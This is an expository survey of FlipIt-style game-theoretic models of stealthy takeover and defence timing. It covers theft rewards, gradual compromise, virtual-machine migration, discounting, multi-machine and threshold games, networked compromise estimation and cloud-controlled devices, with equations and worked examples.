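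Landolt and colleagues also let the defender watch the attacker's progress at every step, which FlipIt assumes the defender cannot do. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender buys a rate of repair in advance and never has to decide when to act. Cosandal and colleagues' defender patches every flaw in order. None of the three models requires the defender to choose when to re-secure the system without knowing whether an intruder is inside, so they cannot show how often the defender should re-secure it while waiting for a patch.

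## What if a takeover is gradual, or stolen secrets cannot be taken back?

FlipIt rewards each player for time in control. If a thief breaks into a server, copies the customer database in one minute and leaves, the thief gains only one minute of control in the game, and the company recovers fully when it reinstalls the server. In reality, reinstalling the server does not undo the theft. Van Dijk and colleagues exclude such one-time thieves from the game.

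A single loss adds nothing to a long-run average, so theft counts only if it can happen again, which means the system must keep producing new secrets. Bowers and colleagues assume this in their example of stolen keys. They convert the one-off cost of a stolen record into a yearly loss of $200 because employees keep creating and changing documents. At that rate, a thief who holds a key for one night costs the company 55 cents.

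A simple correction gives the attacker a fixed reward J for each successful break-in, in addition to its time in control. A blind attacker then wins at most J + δ0/2 per move against a defender who re-secures every δ0, so the defender needs a period shorter than 2·(k1 − J) to drive it out, where k1 is the cost of an attack. If an attack costs 1.5 days of control and the stolen data are worth 1 day, the defender has to re-secure at intervals shorter than 1 day instead of 3. Bowers and colleagues advise owners of very valuable resources to re-secure so often that attackers drop out, but no schedule is fast enough if the stolen data are worth at least as much as the attack costs.

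### Taking over a system piece by piece

Many thefts take longer than a minute. An intruder may start with a few user accounts or part of a key and work up to the whole system. Farhang and Grossklags (2016), in *FlipLeakage*, modelled an attacker who earns something along the way. As in Laszka and colleagues' game, it sees every reset and immediately starts a new attack, which takes an exponentially distributed time with mean m. Its income has three parts:

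- During the attack, it earns in proportion to the share of the system it holds, which grows steadily until it holds everything.
- On completing the attack, it receives a fixed reward J. For example, a stolen key may unlock messages that it collected earlier.
- From then until the defender's next move, it earns B per unit of time, for instance by reading new messages as they arrive.

When the defender re-secures the system, the intruder keeps a fraction *f* of the share it held, where *f* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an intruder needs 8 days to take over a network and the defender re-secures it every 4 days. The intruder holds half of the network when the defender first moves. If *f* is one half, the intruder keeps a quarter of the network and climbs back to half by the next move.

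The defender earns only from the share it still holds. Averaged over *f*, that brings it a quarter of the attack time in an interval in which the attack succeeds. Averaging over the attack times as well shows that the defender's best period solves

k0/m = ¼·(1 − (1 + x)·e^(−x)) + ¾·x²·E₁(x),

where x is δ0/m and E₁(x) is the exponential integral, the area under e^(−t)/t from x to infinity. (Farhang and Grossklags print a slightly different equation, which does not follow from their own pay-offs.)

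The table applies this to the earlier example, where a break-in takes 10 days on average and a defender's move costs 1 day. The first row is the game by Laszka and colleagues, where the attacker gets nothing until its attack is complete.

| Attacker's hold on the system | Defender re-secures every | Defender's benefit | Defender gives up if a move costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, and each reset removes it | 5.3 days | 0.59 | 10 days |
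| Grows steadily, and each reset removes it | 4.5 days | 0.36 | 5 days |
| Grows steadily, and half survives each reset on average | 4.0 days | 0.25 | 2.8 days |

A defender should reset more often against a gradual attacker, but will also give up sooner, because each reset wins back less. Farhang and Grossklags also found that the defender should move faster against a faster attacker, until defending is no longer worthwhile.

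The rewards J and B affect only whether the attacker attacks at all. A large J is less of a threat here than when theft is instant, because the attacker collects it only if the takeover finishes in time, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−δ0/m). For any J, re-securing often enough drives the attacker out. If k1 is 1 day and B is 1, re-securing every 2.5 days drives out an attacker with no J, and every 1.3 days drives out one with a J of 5 days.

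The model has two weaknesses. First, J adds to the attacker's income but not to the defender's loss, so the best period is the same whether the intruder is after trivial information or the company's product designs. Second, the intruder never builds on what it keeps after an imperfect reset. Even if *f* is 1 and the defender's moves remove nothing, the intruder stays at the share it reached in the first interval. A real intruder would carry on until it had the whole system, so the model understates the harm of an incomplete clean-up.

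### Moving a virtual machine before its data leak

An attacker can rent a virtual machine from its victim's cloud provider. If the two machines run on the same physical computer, the attacker may be able to work out the victim's secret keys from how the machines share the computer's memory. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (Anwar, Atia and Guirguis, 2018) studies how often the provider should move the victim's machine to another computer.

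The defender is the provider, which doesn't know which neighbours are hostile. It moves the victim's machine every δ0, at a cost of k0. The attacker can't choose where its machines land, so it launches many. If it launches them at rate α1, the time until one lands next to the victim is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α1, and the attacker's cost is k1·α1 per interval. The provider also resets all passwords and keys after a fixed time T, which makes anything stolen so far useless.

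The attacker gains G(t) from spending a time t next to the victim, and the provider loses the same amount. In the simplest case, G(t) = t, the provider's best period solves the same equation as in Laszka and colleagues' game, with 1/α1 in place of m. A leak that grows in proportion to time is therefore equivalent to time in control. This game adds the option for the attacker to shorten its search by spending more.

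With k0 = 0.3, k1 = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the provider moves the machine every 1.27 units of time in equilibrium, and the attacker launches 0.61 machines per unit of time. The attacker spends 30 percent of the time next to its victim. Moving the machine only slightly reduces the provider's total loss from leaks and moves, to 0.540 per unit of time from 0.545 if it waited until T.

If the attacker launches more machines, the provider should at first move more often, about every 1.0 units when α1 is 1.75. As α1 rises further, the best interval between moves gets longer again. Once α1 exceeds 1/k0, or 3.3, the provider should not move the machine before T, because the attacker finds the victim again so quickly that each move gains less time than it costs.

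This changes if the leak speeds up with time, as it would for a key that is useless until the attacker has most of it. Suppose the attacker finds the victim immediately after every move. If G(t) = t, the provider loses 1 per unit of time however often it moves the machine. If G(t) = t², it loses δ0 per unit of time, where δ0 is the interval between moves, so halving the interval halves the leak. With k0 = 0.5, Anwar and colleagues found that the provider should give up against fast attackers if the leak is proportional to time, but should keep moving the machine more often if the leak grows with the square or cube of time. If the attacker could copy everything useful in the first minute, moving the machine afterwards would save nothing.

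Anwar and colleagues also added a detector that raises an alarm after the attacker has been active for some time. The attacker can't predict exactly when the alarm will come, and chooses how long to stay. The attacker's income falls sharply, and it leaves sooner when the penalty for being caught is higher. Detection therefore encourages short visits, which moving the machine does least to prevent.

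The deadline T limits the attacker's total gain, so even one attack may not be worthwhile. If G(t) = t, neither player acts in equilibrium when k1 is at least T²/2, which is 1.125 in the example.

### When the resource loses value over time

Stolen secrets can also go out of date without a deadline. For example, a product design is worth less to a competitor after the product's launch. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, 2019) models a resource that loses value at a constant rate. If control one unit of time from now is worth a fraction w*i* of control now to player *i*, then controlling the resource forever is worth −1/ln w*i* in total. When w*i* is 0.6, the total is 1.96, the same as just under two units of time in control at the starting value.

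This gives the exact condition for an equilibrium in which neither player ever moves:

k1 ≥ −1/ln w1.

If an attack costs more than the remaining value of the resource, it isn't worth making even if nobody defends. Waiting doesn't help, because discounting reduces the cost of a later attack and the value left to win in the same proportion. The attacker therefore never moves, and the defender has no reason to. When this equilibrium exists it is the only one, and it holds even if the attacker can watch the defender. If an attack costs less than the remaining value, the attacker moves in every equilibrium, while the defender may or may not.

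A finite total also makes one-off payments matter. If the resource loses half its value every 69 days, the total is just under 100 days of control, so an exploit that costs as much as 100 days of control is not worth buying.

#### Three equilibria in one game

The defender starts in control, when the resource is worth most, so discounting gives it an advantage. If both players use exponential strategies, their benefits are:

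- β0 = 1 − α1/(α0 + α1 − ln w0) − k0·α0
- β1 = α1/(α0 + α1 − ln w1) − k1·α1

Since −ln w*i* is positive, an attacker who discounts does as well as one who doesn't but faces a defender whose rate of play is higher by −ln w1. Discounting always slows the defender's best response, because the defender bears the cost of each move now and gains control later. The attacker may speed up or slow down, because it also benefits from taking the resource early, while it is still valuable.

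Without discounting, there is only one equilibrium when both players play periodically, and only one when both play exponentially. With discounting, there can be up to three. The table shows an example with k0 = 0.16, k1 = 0.75, w0 = 0.42 and w1 = 0.995.

| Defender moves on average every | Attacker moves on average every | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 13.0 units | 0.92 | 0.88 |
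| 28 units | 5.2 units | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 4.3 units | 3.1 units | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Both players do best when the defender never moves. Their benefits can add up to more than 1 because they care about different periods. The defender's total stake is worth 1.2 units of time and the attacker's is worth 200, so the defender has the resource while the defender still cares about it, and the attacker gets it later.

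Most combinations of costs and discount rates give only one equilibrium. When there are several, the defender never moves in at least one of them, and the theory does not predict which one the players will reach. The benefit of 0.92 also holds only if the assumed discount rate is right. A manager who will leave in a year may discount the future this steeply when the company should not, and Merlevede and colleagues warn that neglecting long-term consequences can falsely justify weak security.

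#### Schedules that slow down

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that moving at regular intervals beats moving at irregular ones, but their proof does not carry over to a resource that loses value. Against an exponential defender, a periodic attacker still does better than an exponential one with the same rate of play, but partly because its first move comes, on average, after half an interval rather than a whole one.

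Suppose the resource loses 39 percent of its value per unit of time, the defender moves at a rate of 0.3, the attacker moves at a rate of 0.5, and each attack costs 0.3. The attacker's benefit is 0.23 with exponential play and 0.35 with periodic play. If the exponential attacker also strikes once at time 0, its benefit rises to 0.47. The best strategy therefore depends on whether the rules allow a strike at time 0.

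If a resource loses value over time, moves at constant intervals also protect less and less value. In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing*, Merlevede and colleagues therefore spaced the moves so that the resource produces equal value between them. If the resource loses 63 percent of its value each year and each interval covers a quarter of its total value, a defender might move after 1.6, 5.6, 11.8 and 25 months, and then never again. This schedule suits a fixed set of secrets that are going out of date. A mail server that receives new messages every day keeps its value, so its owner has no such reason to slow down.

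### What happens to the constant schedule

| Change to the game | Best interval between the defender's moves | Are equal intervals still best? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for each break-in | Shorter, if any interval can drive the attacker out | Not necessarily, if the attacker stays |
| Gradual takeover and incomplete recovery | Shorter, but the defender gives up sooner | Farhang and Grossklags assume so |
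| Leak that speeds up with time | Shorter, even against fast attackers | Yes, against rare attacks at random moments |
| Resource that loses value | Longer | Not always; lengthening intervals may suit it better |

The entries for fixed rewards and accelerating leaks follow from a short calculation. Suppose a blind attacker strikes rarely, at random moments, and gains G(t) from holding the system for a time t. If X is the length of the defender's intervals, the defender loses on average

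α1·E[∫₀^X G(t) dt] / E[X]

per unit of time. With G(t) = t, this is the earlier formula α1·E[X²]/(2·E[X]), which is smallest when all intervals are equal. If the leak speeds up with time, long intervals do even more damage, so regularity matters more. But if the thief takes everything at once and G(t) is always J, the loss is α1·J for any schedule. Re-securing more often, or more regularly, then helps only if it makes the attacker strike less often.

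## How does the game extend from one resource to a network of machines?

Organisations rarely depend on a single machine. An intruder may need several passwords to reach a database, or may reach it through any one of a dozen servers. The defender then has to decide how to spread its moves over the machines. It may also want to know which machines an intruder holds, so it can clean them. Most extensions of FlipIt deal only with the timing of moves, because the defender in the original game has no evidence of where the attacker is.

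### All machines or any one of them

Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014), in *FlipThem*, extended the game to several resources, each with its own move cost. They studied two rules for who controls the whole system:

- **AND:** the attacker controls the system only while it holds every resource. For example, a payment may need signatures from two different keys.
- **OR:** the attacker controls the system while it holds at least one resource. For example, two servers may store copies of the same customer records.

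They also compared two ways of timing the moves. A player can give each machine its own independent schedule, or synchronise the moves by always making them on all machines at once.

Suppose there are two machines and both players use exponential strategies. The defender moves on each machine at rate α0 and the attacker at rate α1. On a single machine, the attacker has control if the latest move by either player was its own, which is true for a fraction α1/(α0 + α1) of the time. Under the AND rule, the attacker's control share of the whole system depends on the timing:

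- **Both players move independently.** The attacker must hold both machines at once, and the two are unrelated, so its share is (α1/(α0 + α1))².
- **Only the attacker synchronises.** Each of its moves takes the whole system, and any defender move on either machine ends its control. Defender moves arrive at a total rate of 2·α0, so the attacker's share is α1/(α1 + 2·α0).
- **Only the defender synchronises.** The attacker must have hit both machines since the defender's last move. Its share is 1 − 2·α0/(α0 + α1) + α0/(α0 + 2·α1).
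- **Both synchronise.** The two machines behave like one, and the share is α1/(α0 + α1).

Under the OR rule the players swap roles, because the defender now needs both machines. The table shows the attacker's share when α0 and α1 are equal.

| Defender's moves | Attacker's moves | Attacker needs both machines | Attacker needs one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1/4 | 3/4 |
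| Independent | Synchronised | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Synchronised | Independent | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Synchronised | Synchronised | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each player makes the same number of moves in every row, so costs are equal and only the timing matters. The player who needs both machines should move on both at the same time, and the player who needs only one should move on each independently. Therefore, if an intruder needs every key, the defender should replace the keys at different times. If any one key is enough, the defender should replace them all at once.

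The benefit of synchronising grows with the number of machines. With ten machines, equal rates and the AND rule, an attacker who synchronises against an independent defender holds the system for 1/11 of the time, compared with less than a thousandth for an attacker who moves independently. But synchronising forces a player to use the same rate everywhere, so an attacker whose costs differ greatly between machines may do better with separate schedules. For a defender under the OR rule whose costs differ greatly, Laszka and colleagues advise keeping the schedules aligned but using different rates, such as replacing a key that is cheap to replace at every reset and an expensive one at every third reset.

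### Schedules that are neither independent nor synchronised

A defender who moves periodically can do better than either of these options by staggering its moves. Suppose it re-secures each of two machines every 6 days, and an attacker takes both at a random moment. The attacker's average time in control is the average wait until the next reset of either machine (AND) or until both have been reset (OR).

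| Defender's schedule | Attacker needs both | Attacker needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines on the same day | 3 days | 3 days |
| Independent starting times | 2 days | 4 days |
| Alternating, 3 days apart | 1.5 days | 4.5 days |

Staggering the resets of two machines halves the attacker's gain if the attacker needs both. If the attacker needs only one, resetting them on the same day is best, because the attacker then gains nothing by taking the second machine.

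To search more widely, Laszka and colleagues considered all attack strategies in which the next move depends only on the time since the attacker last moved on each machine. They divided time into steps and used unknowns for how often, in the long run, the attacker is in each situation and takes each action. The attacker's benefit is a weighted sum of these unknowns, so linear programming, a standard method for maximising such sums under constraints, finds the best of these attacks. However, the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of machines, and they solved only examples with two.

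In one example under the AND rule, the defender re-secures machines at exponentially distributed intervals, averaging 10 days for machine A and 3.3 days for machine B. Each takeover reduces the attacker's payoff by the equivalent of 1 day of control for A and half a day for B. The best attack is a 6-day cycle in which the attacker takes B alone about halfway through and both machines at the end. The attacker takes B more often because it loses B more often and retaking B reduces its payoff less.

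With a fixed budget and equal move costs on both machines, the defender did best by moving periodically, 3.4 times as often on A, which costs the attacker more to retake. The defender should still protect B, because otherwise the attacker would take B once and then only have to compete for A.

As in the original game, a blind attacker does worse against a defender who moves at regular intervals. When the attacker's moves cost 0.1 on one machine and 0.2 on the other, the defender's best benefit was 0.22 with exponential schedules and 0.62 with periodic ones, which could drive the attacker out of the game.

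They also looked for an equilibrium by having the two players take turns switching to their best replies. The process usually ended in a cycle, which they took as a sign that no equilibrium exists. This is weak evidence, because two periodic players competing for a single machine also fail to settle this way, even though that game has an equilibrium.

### When enough machines must fall

Many systems fall between AND and OR. A website may survive losing a few servers but not most of them, and some protocols that let servers agree on a result fail once more than a third of the servers are compromised. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) analyses a system of n machines that the attacker controls while it holds at least t of them.

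In their main version, the defender resets all the machines at once, at exponentially distributed intervals with rate α0 and a cost of k0 per full reset. The attacker takes one machine at a time, at a total rate α1 and a cost of k1 per machine. It controls the system if its last t moves all came after the latest reset. Each move in the game is the attacker's with probability α1/(α0 + α1), so the benefits are:

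- β0 = 1 − (α1/(α0 + α1))^t − k0·α0
- β1 = (α1/(α0 + α1))^t − k1·α1

The total number of machines, n, does not appear, because an attacker can pick any t machines and ignore the rest. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives the equilibrium rates:

- α0 = t·k1·k0^(t−1) / (k0 + k1)^(t+1)
- α1 = t·k0^t / (k0 + k1)^(t+1)

At these rates, the attacker's benefit is positive only if (t − 1)·k1 is less than k0; otherwise, the attacker would rather stop playing. A defender can thus deter attackers by requiring them to take more machines, provided that the cost of a full reset grows more slowly than the number of machines they need. Leslie and colleagues think this is realistic for a cloud system that staff can restore in one go. It is less realistic for passwords, since making everyone in a large organisation choose a new one is very disruptive.

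The attacker's exact drop-out rate is not in their paper, but it follows from the benefit formula. The attacker's control share per move is largest when α1 = (t − 1)·α0, and it no longer covers the cost k1 once

α0 ≥ (t − 1)^(t−1) / (t^t · k1).

For t = 1, this is 1/k1, the drop-out rate for exponential play on a single machine. Leslie and colleagues give a higher rate, which they call very conservative. The table assumes that a full reset costs 1 day of control and taking a machine costs the attacker 0.2 days.

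| Machines the attacker needs | Attacker's control share in equilibrium | Attacker's benefit in equilibrium | Defender's benefit in equilibrium | Defender's benefit from driving the attacker out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.03 | none possible |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.07 | none possible |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 7 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | 0.72 |

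With seven machines there is no equilibrium because, as in the basic game, the defender would slow down once the attacker had left. Leslie and colleagues avoid this by requiring the defender to keep moving at a minimum rate, and they count it as an equilibrium when the attacker stays out and the defender moves at that minimum. This is correct only if the minimum is at least the drop-out rate, the rate that makes the attacker leave. If the defender almost never reset anything, an attacker could take the machines it needs and keep them while rarely having to move.

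In a second version, the defender resets one randomly chosen machine at a time. Whether the attacker controls one machine is then independent of whether it controls the others, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that it controls at least t of them. Leslie and colleagues could solve this version only numerically. If the attacker controls each machine a third of the time and needs two machines out of three, it controls the system 26 percent of the time. If it needs six out of nine, this falls to 4 percent, although both players then have to make three times as many moves.

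### Different costs on different machines

Some machines are easier to patch or attack than others, so *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) gives each machine its own costs and rates of play. Both sides wait an exponentially distributed time between moves.

A change of control on one machine matters only if the attacker holds exactly t − 1 of the others. Call the probability of this Q. Moving slightly faster on the machine raises the defender's control share there by α1/(α0 + α1)² per unit of extra rate, and the gain must equal the cost. The same applies to the attacker, so in equilibrium

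- Q·α1/(α0 + α1)² = k0
- Q·α0/(α0 + α1)² = k1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives α1/α0 = k0/k1. On every machine, the players' rates are thus in inverse proportion to their costs, and both players spend the same amount. The equilibrium rates are:

- α0 = Q·k1/(k0 + k1)²
- α1 = Q·k0/(k0 + k1)²

(The paper defines Q as the probability that the attacker holds at least t of the other machines, but its numerical examples fit exactly t − 1.)

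An attacker who needs every machine keeps playing only if the defender's control shares, k1/(k0 + k1) for each machine, add up to less than 1.

For example, suppose a move costs the defender 1 day on each of two machines, and costs the attacker half a day on machine A and 1 day on machine B. The defender's shares are 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 0.83, so the attacker keeps playing. The defender re-secures A every 9 days and B every 6 days on average, and the attacker controls the system for a third of the time, with a benefit of 0.06. If the attacker also needed a third machine, where a move cost the defender 1 day and the attacker a quarter of a day, the sum would rise to 1.03 and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. An extra machine can therefore deter an attacker even if it is poorly defended.

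Leslie and colleagues checked whether the players would drop out completely. They did not rule out in general that the defender might do better by abandoning some of its machines, though it would not do better in the example with two machines.

To calculate these rates, each player would have to know the other's costs. Leslie and colleagues therefore simulated players who only count each other's moves. After each period, a player averages all the rates it has seen from its opponent and chooses its best reply to that average, a procedure called fictitious play. In their experiments, the rates settled at the equilibrium whenever it gave both players a benefit of at least zero. In one example where the equilibrium would have given the defender a benefit of −0.04, the defender repeatedly dropped out, waited until the attacker had slowed down, and came back.

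They had no proof that the rates always settle. The procedure also requires the defender to count the attacker's moves, which contradicts the premise that attacks are stealthy. *Game theory applied to cybersecurity threat mitigation* (2018), a thesis that Leslie and Smart supervised, went further by assuming that players don't know the formulas for their own benefits either. Its strategies evolve over many rounds of simulated play. Later simulators such as PoolFlip also let software players learn the game.

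### Many machines and a limited budget

In all these games, players can move as often as they like, with a fixed amount deducted from their payoff for each move. Zhang and colleagues instead limited how much each side can do. Their attacker sees every reset and needs time to break in, and their defender sees nothing. The machines don't affect each other, and each has its own value v per unit of time to whoever controls it.

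After each reset of a machine, the attacker either starts an attack immediately, with probability p, or leaves the machine alone until the next reset. If the defender resets the machine at rate α0 and every attack takes a fixed time m, the machine contributes the following amounts to the players' benefits:

- to the defender, v·(1 − p·(1 − α0·m) − k0·α0)
- to the attacker, v·p·(1 − α0·(m + k1))

The defender's reset rates across all machines may add up to at most B per unit of time. The attacker may have at most M attacks in progress on average.

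Each reset wins the defender p·m units of control on average and costs k0, so its net gain is v·(p·m − k0). In equilibrium this gain is the same for every machine that the defender resets, since otherwise the defender would shift resets to the machines with a higher gain. If it can't defend every machine, it gives up those with the lowest v·(m − k0), which the attacker takes once and keeps. These machines have little value, are quickly compromised or cost a lot to reset.

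Zhang and colleagues found six types of equilibrium. The defender either uses up its budget or has some left. In either case, the attacker may use up its own budget, attack every machine after every reset, or have no target left on which further attacks would bring a net gain. If the defender has budget left, extra resets must bring it no net gain, so the attacker attacks each machine with probability p = k0/m.

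The game always has at least one equilibrium and can have several. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, two machines are each worth 1 per day, the defender can make one reset every 3 days, and the attacker can spend a fifth of the time attacking one machine.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time an attack takes | 2 days | 1 day |
| Cost of a reset | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of an attack | 1 | 3.5 |

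In one equilibrium, the defender resets each machine every 6 days, and the attacker attacks machine 1 after 15 percent of its resets and machine 2 after 90 percent. The defender's benefit is 0.98 out of a possible 2. In the other equilibria, the defender resets machine 1 every 3 days and abandons machine 2, and its benefit is between 0.83 and 0.87.

#### Announcing a schedule for many machines

A defender who commits to its schedule first can do much better. Under the even schedule in the example, the attacker gains equally from spending its limited attack time on either machine. If the defender resets machine 1 very slightly less often and machine 2 very slightly more, the attacker does best to spend all that time on machine 1, which is then attacked after 60 percent of its resets. The defender's benefit rises to nearly 1.43, because machine 1 takes longer to break into, so the same attack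 time does less damage there.

Finding the best schedule to announce is difficult when there are many machines. The attacker's reply is simple, though. It ranks the machines by return per unit of attack time and attacks them in that order until its budget runs out, so it attacks at most one machine only some of the time. This sorts the machines into four groups:

- defended machines that the attacker attacks after every reset
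- at most one defended machine that it attacks only sometimes
- machines defended well enough that it leaves them alone
- undefended machines that it takes and keeps

Zhang and colleagues proved that once the return on the partly attacked machine is fixed, the defender should set its rates so that the attacker would earn the same return on every other defended machine, with at most one exception. Each machine's group then determines its value to the defender and how much of both budgets it uses. Their algorithm tries every choice of partly attacked machine and exception. It sorts the remaining machines into groups by dynamic programming, which builds the best plan for many machines from the best plans for fewer. The resulting schedule is close to optimal, and the computing time grows polynomially with the number of machines.

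### Machines that infect each other

In a real network, an intruder often uses one compromised computer to break into the next. FlipNet, a 2017 extension that Zhang and colleagues mention, places the resources in a network. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (Collins, Gherna and colleagues, 2025) also models a network, but it estimates which machines are currently compromised from a record of alarms and past cleanings. It leaves out move costs and does not address when the defender should clean.

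Their model moves in time steps. Each machine is either compromised (x = 1) or clean (x = 0), and a link from one machine to another means that an intruder can spread along it. One extra node stands for the outside world, which is always compromised and which the defender can't clean. The probability that a machine is compromised in the next step is

f · [x + (1 − x)·(1 − Π(1 − ρ·x′))].

The product Π runs over all machines with a link to this one. For each of them, x′ is its current state and ρ is the chance that, if compromised, it infects this machine within one step. The term in round brackets after (1 − x) is therefore the chance that at least one neighbour infects this machine. The factor f is 1 if the defender does not clean the machine, and otherwise it is the probability that the cleaning fails.

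The defender never sees x and relies instead on an intrusion detection system, software that looks for signs of a break-in. After every step, this software raises an alarm on each compromised machine with probability p and stays silent on each clean one with probability q.

#### Why the exact answer takes too long

Because the machines are connected, an alarm on one is also evidence about its neighbours. Suppose machine A has a 50 percent chance of being compromised, machine B is certainly clean, and a compromised A infects B with probability 10 percent per step. After one step, B has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If a detection system that is right 80 percent of the time then raises an alarm on A, A's probability of compromise rises to 80 percent and B's to 8 percent, before the defender checks B's own alarm.

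The exact method for using all such evidence, the Boolean Kalman filter, stores a probability for every possible combination of clean and compromised machines. It also needs the probability of moving from each combination to every other. A network of n machines has 2^n combinations, so 14 machines have 16,384 combinations and 268 million transitions, and the calculation for that network took hours. A network of 30 machines would have more than a billion combinations.

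#### Tracking each machine separately

Collins and colleagues store only one probability per machine, an approach known as mean-field analysis that researchers also use for epidemics. They put these probabilities in place of x and x′ in the infection formula and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to each machine's own alarm. If P is the probability before the alarm, the probability after it is

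p·P / (p·P + (1 − q)·(1 − P)).

If there is no alarm, (1 − p) replaces p and q replaces (1 − q). The estimator classifies a machine as compromised if the result is above one half.

For example, suppose a machine is compromised with probability 10 percent and has links from the outside world and from a neighbour that is compromised with probability 50 percent. Each link transmits an infection with probability 0.1 per step, and p and q are both 0.8. After one step, the probability that the machine is compromised is 23 percent. An alarm raises it to 55 percent, while silence lowers it to 7 percent. If the defender cleans the machine in that step and cleaning fails 20 percent of the time, the probability is 5 percent before an alarm and 16 percent after one.

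The computation per step grows with the number of machines and links rather than doubling with each new machine. But the estimator ignores connections between machines, so in the example with A and B, an alarm on A leaves the estimate for B at 5 percent instead of raising it to 8 percent.

Collins and colleagues proved that each step of their method is exact if the machines' states are independent before it. They justify assuming independence by noting that, of all the joint distributions that match the machines' individual probabilities, the independent one has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond what the defender knows. But an infection step normally makes neighbours' states depend on each other, so in general the errors can accumulate. The paper lists proving a limit on these errors as an open problem.

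#### How accurate the estimates are

Collins and colleagues tested the estimator in 20-step simulations, repeated 100 times. All the machines began clean, but both methods initially gave each machine a 50 percent probability of being compromised. The defender cleaned two randomly chosen machines per step. On rings and random networks of 5 to 10 nodes, the fast estimator classified almost as many machines correctly as the exact filter. The two methods also had similar accuracy on an 11-node computer network where the detection system missed 80 percent of compromised machines but never raised a false alarm.

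Only the fast estimator could be run on larger networks. On rings of up to 300 nodes, it classified about 93 percent of the machines correctly, but labelling every machine clean would have been right about 99 percent of the time. Infection spreads slowly around a ring. With a 10 percent chance of infection per link and step, no more than about four machines on average would be compromised after 20 steps. Much of the estimator's error probably comes from its starting assumption that half the machines are compromised. Accuracy also rose on the largest random networks, perhaps because an intruder there reaches nearly every machine within a few steps, which again makes the answer easy to guess. The comparison with the exact filter is better evidence, but it covers only small networks.

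The estimates could help a defender decide where to clean. In the worked example, a clean machine stays clean for about 7 steps on average if its neighbours don't change. If cleaning fails 20 percent of the time, cleaning the machine after an alarm wins back 0.55 · 0.8 · 7, or about 3 steps of control, but cleaning it when there was no alarm wins back only 0.4 steps. If each cleaning is as bad for the defender as losing 1 step of control, the defender should clean only after an alarm. The calculation assumes that the intruder keeps spreading at the same rate, as it does in Collins and colleagues' model. A real attacker who knew the rule could hold back on machines where they expected to set off an alarm.

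## How is the game applied to cloud-controlled devices and industrial plants?

FlipIt normally assigns a fixed value to each day of controlling the resource. This suits a file server, but not a server that sends commands to a machine, because an intruder who controls the server gains little if the machine ignores its commands. Cars, delivery drones and traffic lights can take commands from cloud servers, and many of them could fall back on their own on-board control.

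*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) models a cloud-controlled device using a three-player game called CloudControl. An attacker and the cloud's administrator, who is the defender, play periodic FlipIt for control of the server. The device decides whether to obey commands that may come from either of them.

### A device that cannot tell who sent the command

The device's decision is part of a signalling game, in which a sender knows something that the receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver draws conclusions from the message and then acts. In CloudControl, the sender is whoever controls the cloud, and the device, as receiver, does not know who that is. The sender chooses between a high-risk command, which differs a lot from what the device would have done by itself, and a low-risk one, which does not.

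Before a command arrives, the device has a prior belief *p*, the probability that the attacker is in control. Most signalling games assume a value for *p*. In CloudControl, *p* is the share of time the attacker controls the server in the FlipIt game. If that share is 15 percent, a command that arrives at a random moment has a 15 percent chance of coming from the attacker.

The device learns little more from the command itself, because the attacker has a reason to imitate the administrator. If only the attacker sent high-risk commands, the device would refuse them all, and the attacker would switch to low-risk ones. Pawlick and colleagues found just one equilibrium in which the commands reveal the sender, and in it the device obeys neither sender. In their other equilibria, both senders choose the same kind of command, so the device's belief stays at *p*.

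The device then compares obeying with using its own control. Suppose it gains 1 by obeying a high-risk command from the administrator and loses 4 by obeying one from the attacker. If *p* is the probability that the attacker sent the command, the expected gain from obeying is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, so the device should obey if *p* is at most 0.2.

### The Gestalt equilibrium

The device's answer determines what control of the cloud is worth. Write V0 and V1 for the value of a day of control to the administrator and the attacker, and c0 and c1 for what a move costs them in money. Their move costs in time are then k0 = c0/V0 and k1 = c1/V1. Inserting these into the equilibrium of the periodic game gives the attacker's control share, which depends only on the ratio r = k0/k1:

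- If r is at most 1, p = r/2.
- If r is above 1, p = 1 − 1/(2·r).

If control is worth nothing to the attacker, it never moves and *p* is 0. If control is worth something to the attacker but nothing to the administrator, the attacker moves once and keeps control of the cloud forever, so *p* is 1.

The FlipIt game uses V0 and V1 from the signalling game, which in turn uses *p* from the FlipIt game. Pawlick and colleagues define a Gestalt equilibrium as a set of values that satisfies both games at once. It is a fixed point, meaning that if the players start from this *p* and work out how the device responds, what control is then worth and how often each side moves, they arrive at the same *p*.

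The equilibrium depends on how the device's gains from obeying change as *p* rises. Pawlick and colleagues assume that obeying the administrator's low-risk commands helps the device and obeying the attacker's high-risk ones harms it. The administrator's high-risk commands and the attacker's low-risk ones could either help or harm it, and Pawlick and colleagues solve the case in which both help. In that case, the device always obeys, and both senders use high-risk commands when *p* is below the device's limit and low-risk commands otherwise.

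For example, suppose the limit is 0.2 and each move costs the administrator 1. A day of control is worth 4 to the administrator and 6 to the attacker if the device carries out high-risk commands, and 3 and 1 respectively if it carries out only low-risk ones.

| Cost of an attack | *p* if the device obeys high-risk commands | *p* if it refuses them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.03 | The device obeys high-risk commands |
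| 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | No stable outcome |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.21 | The device obeys only low-risk commands |

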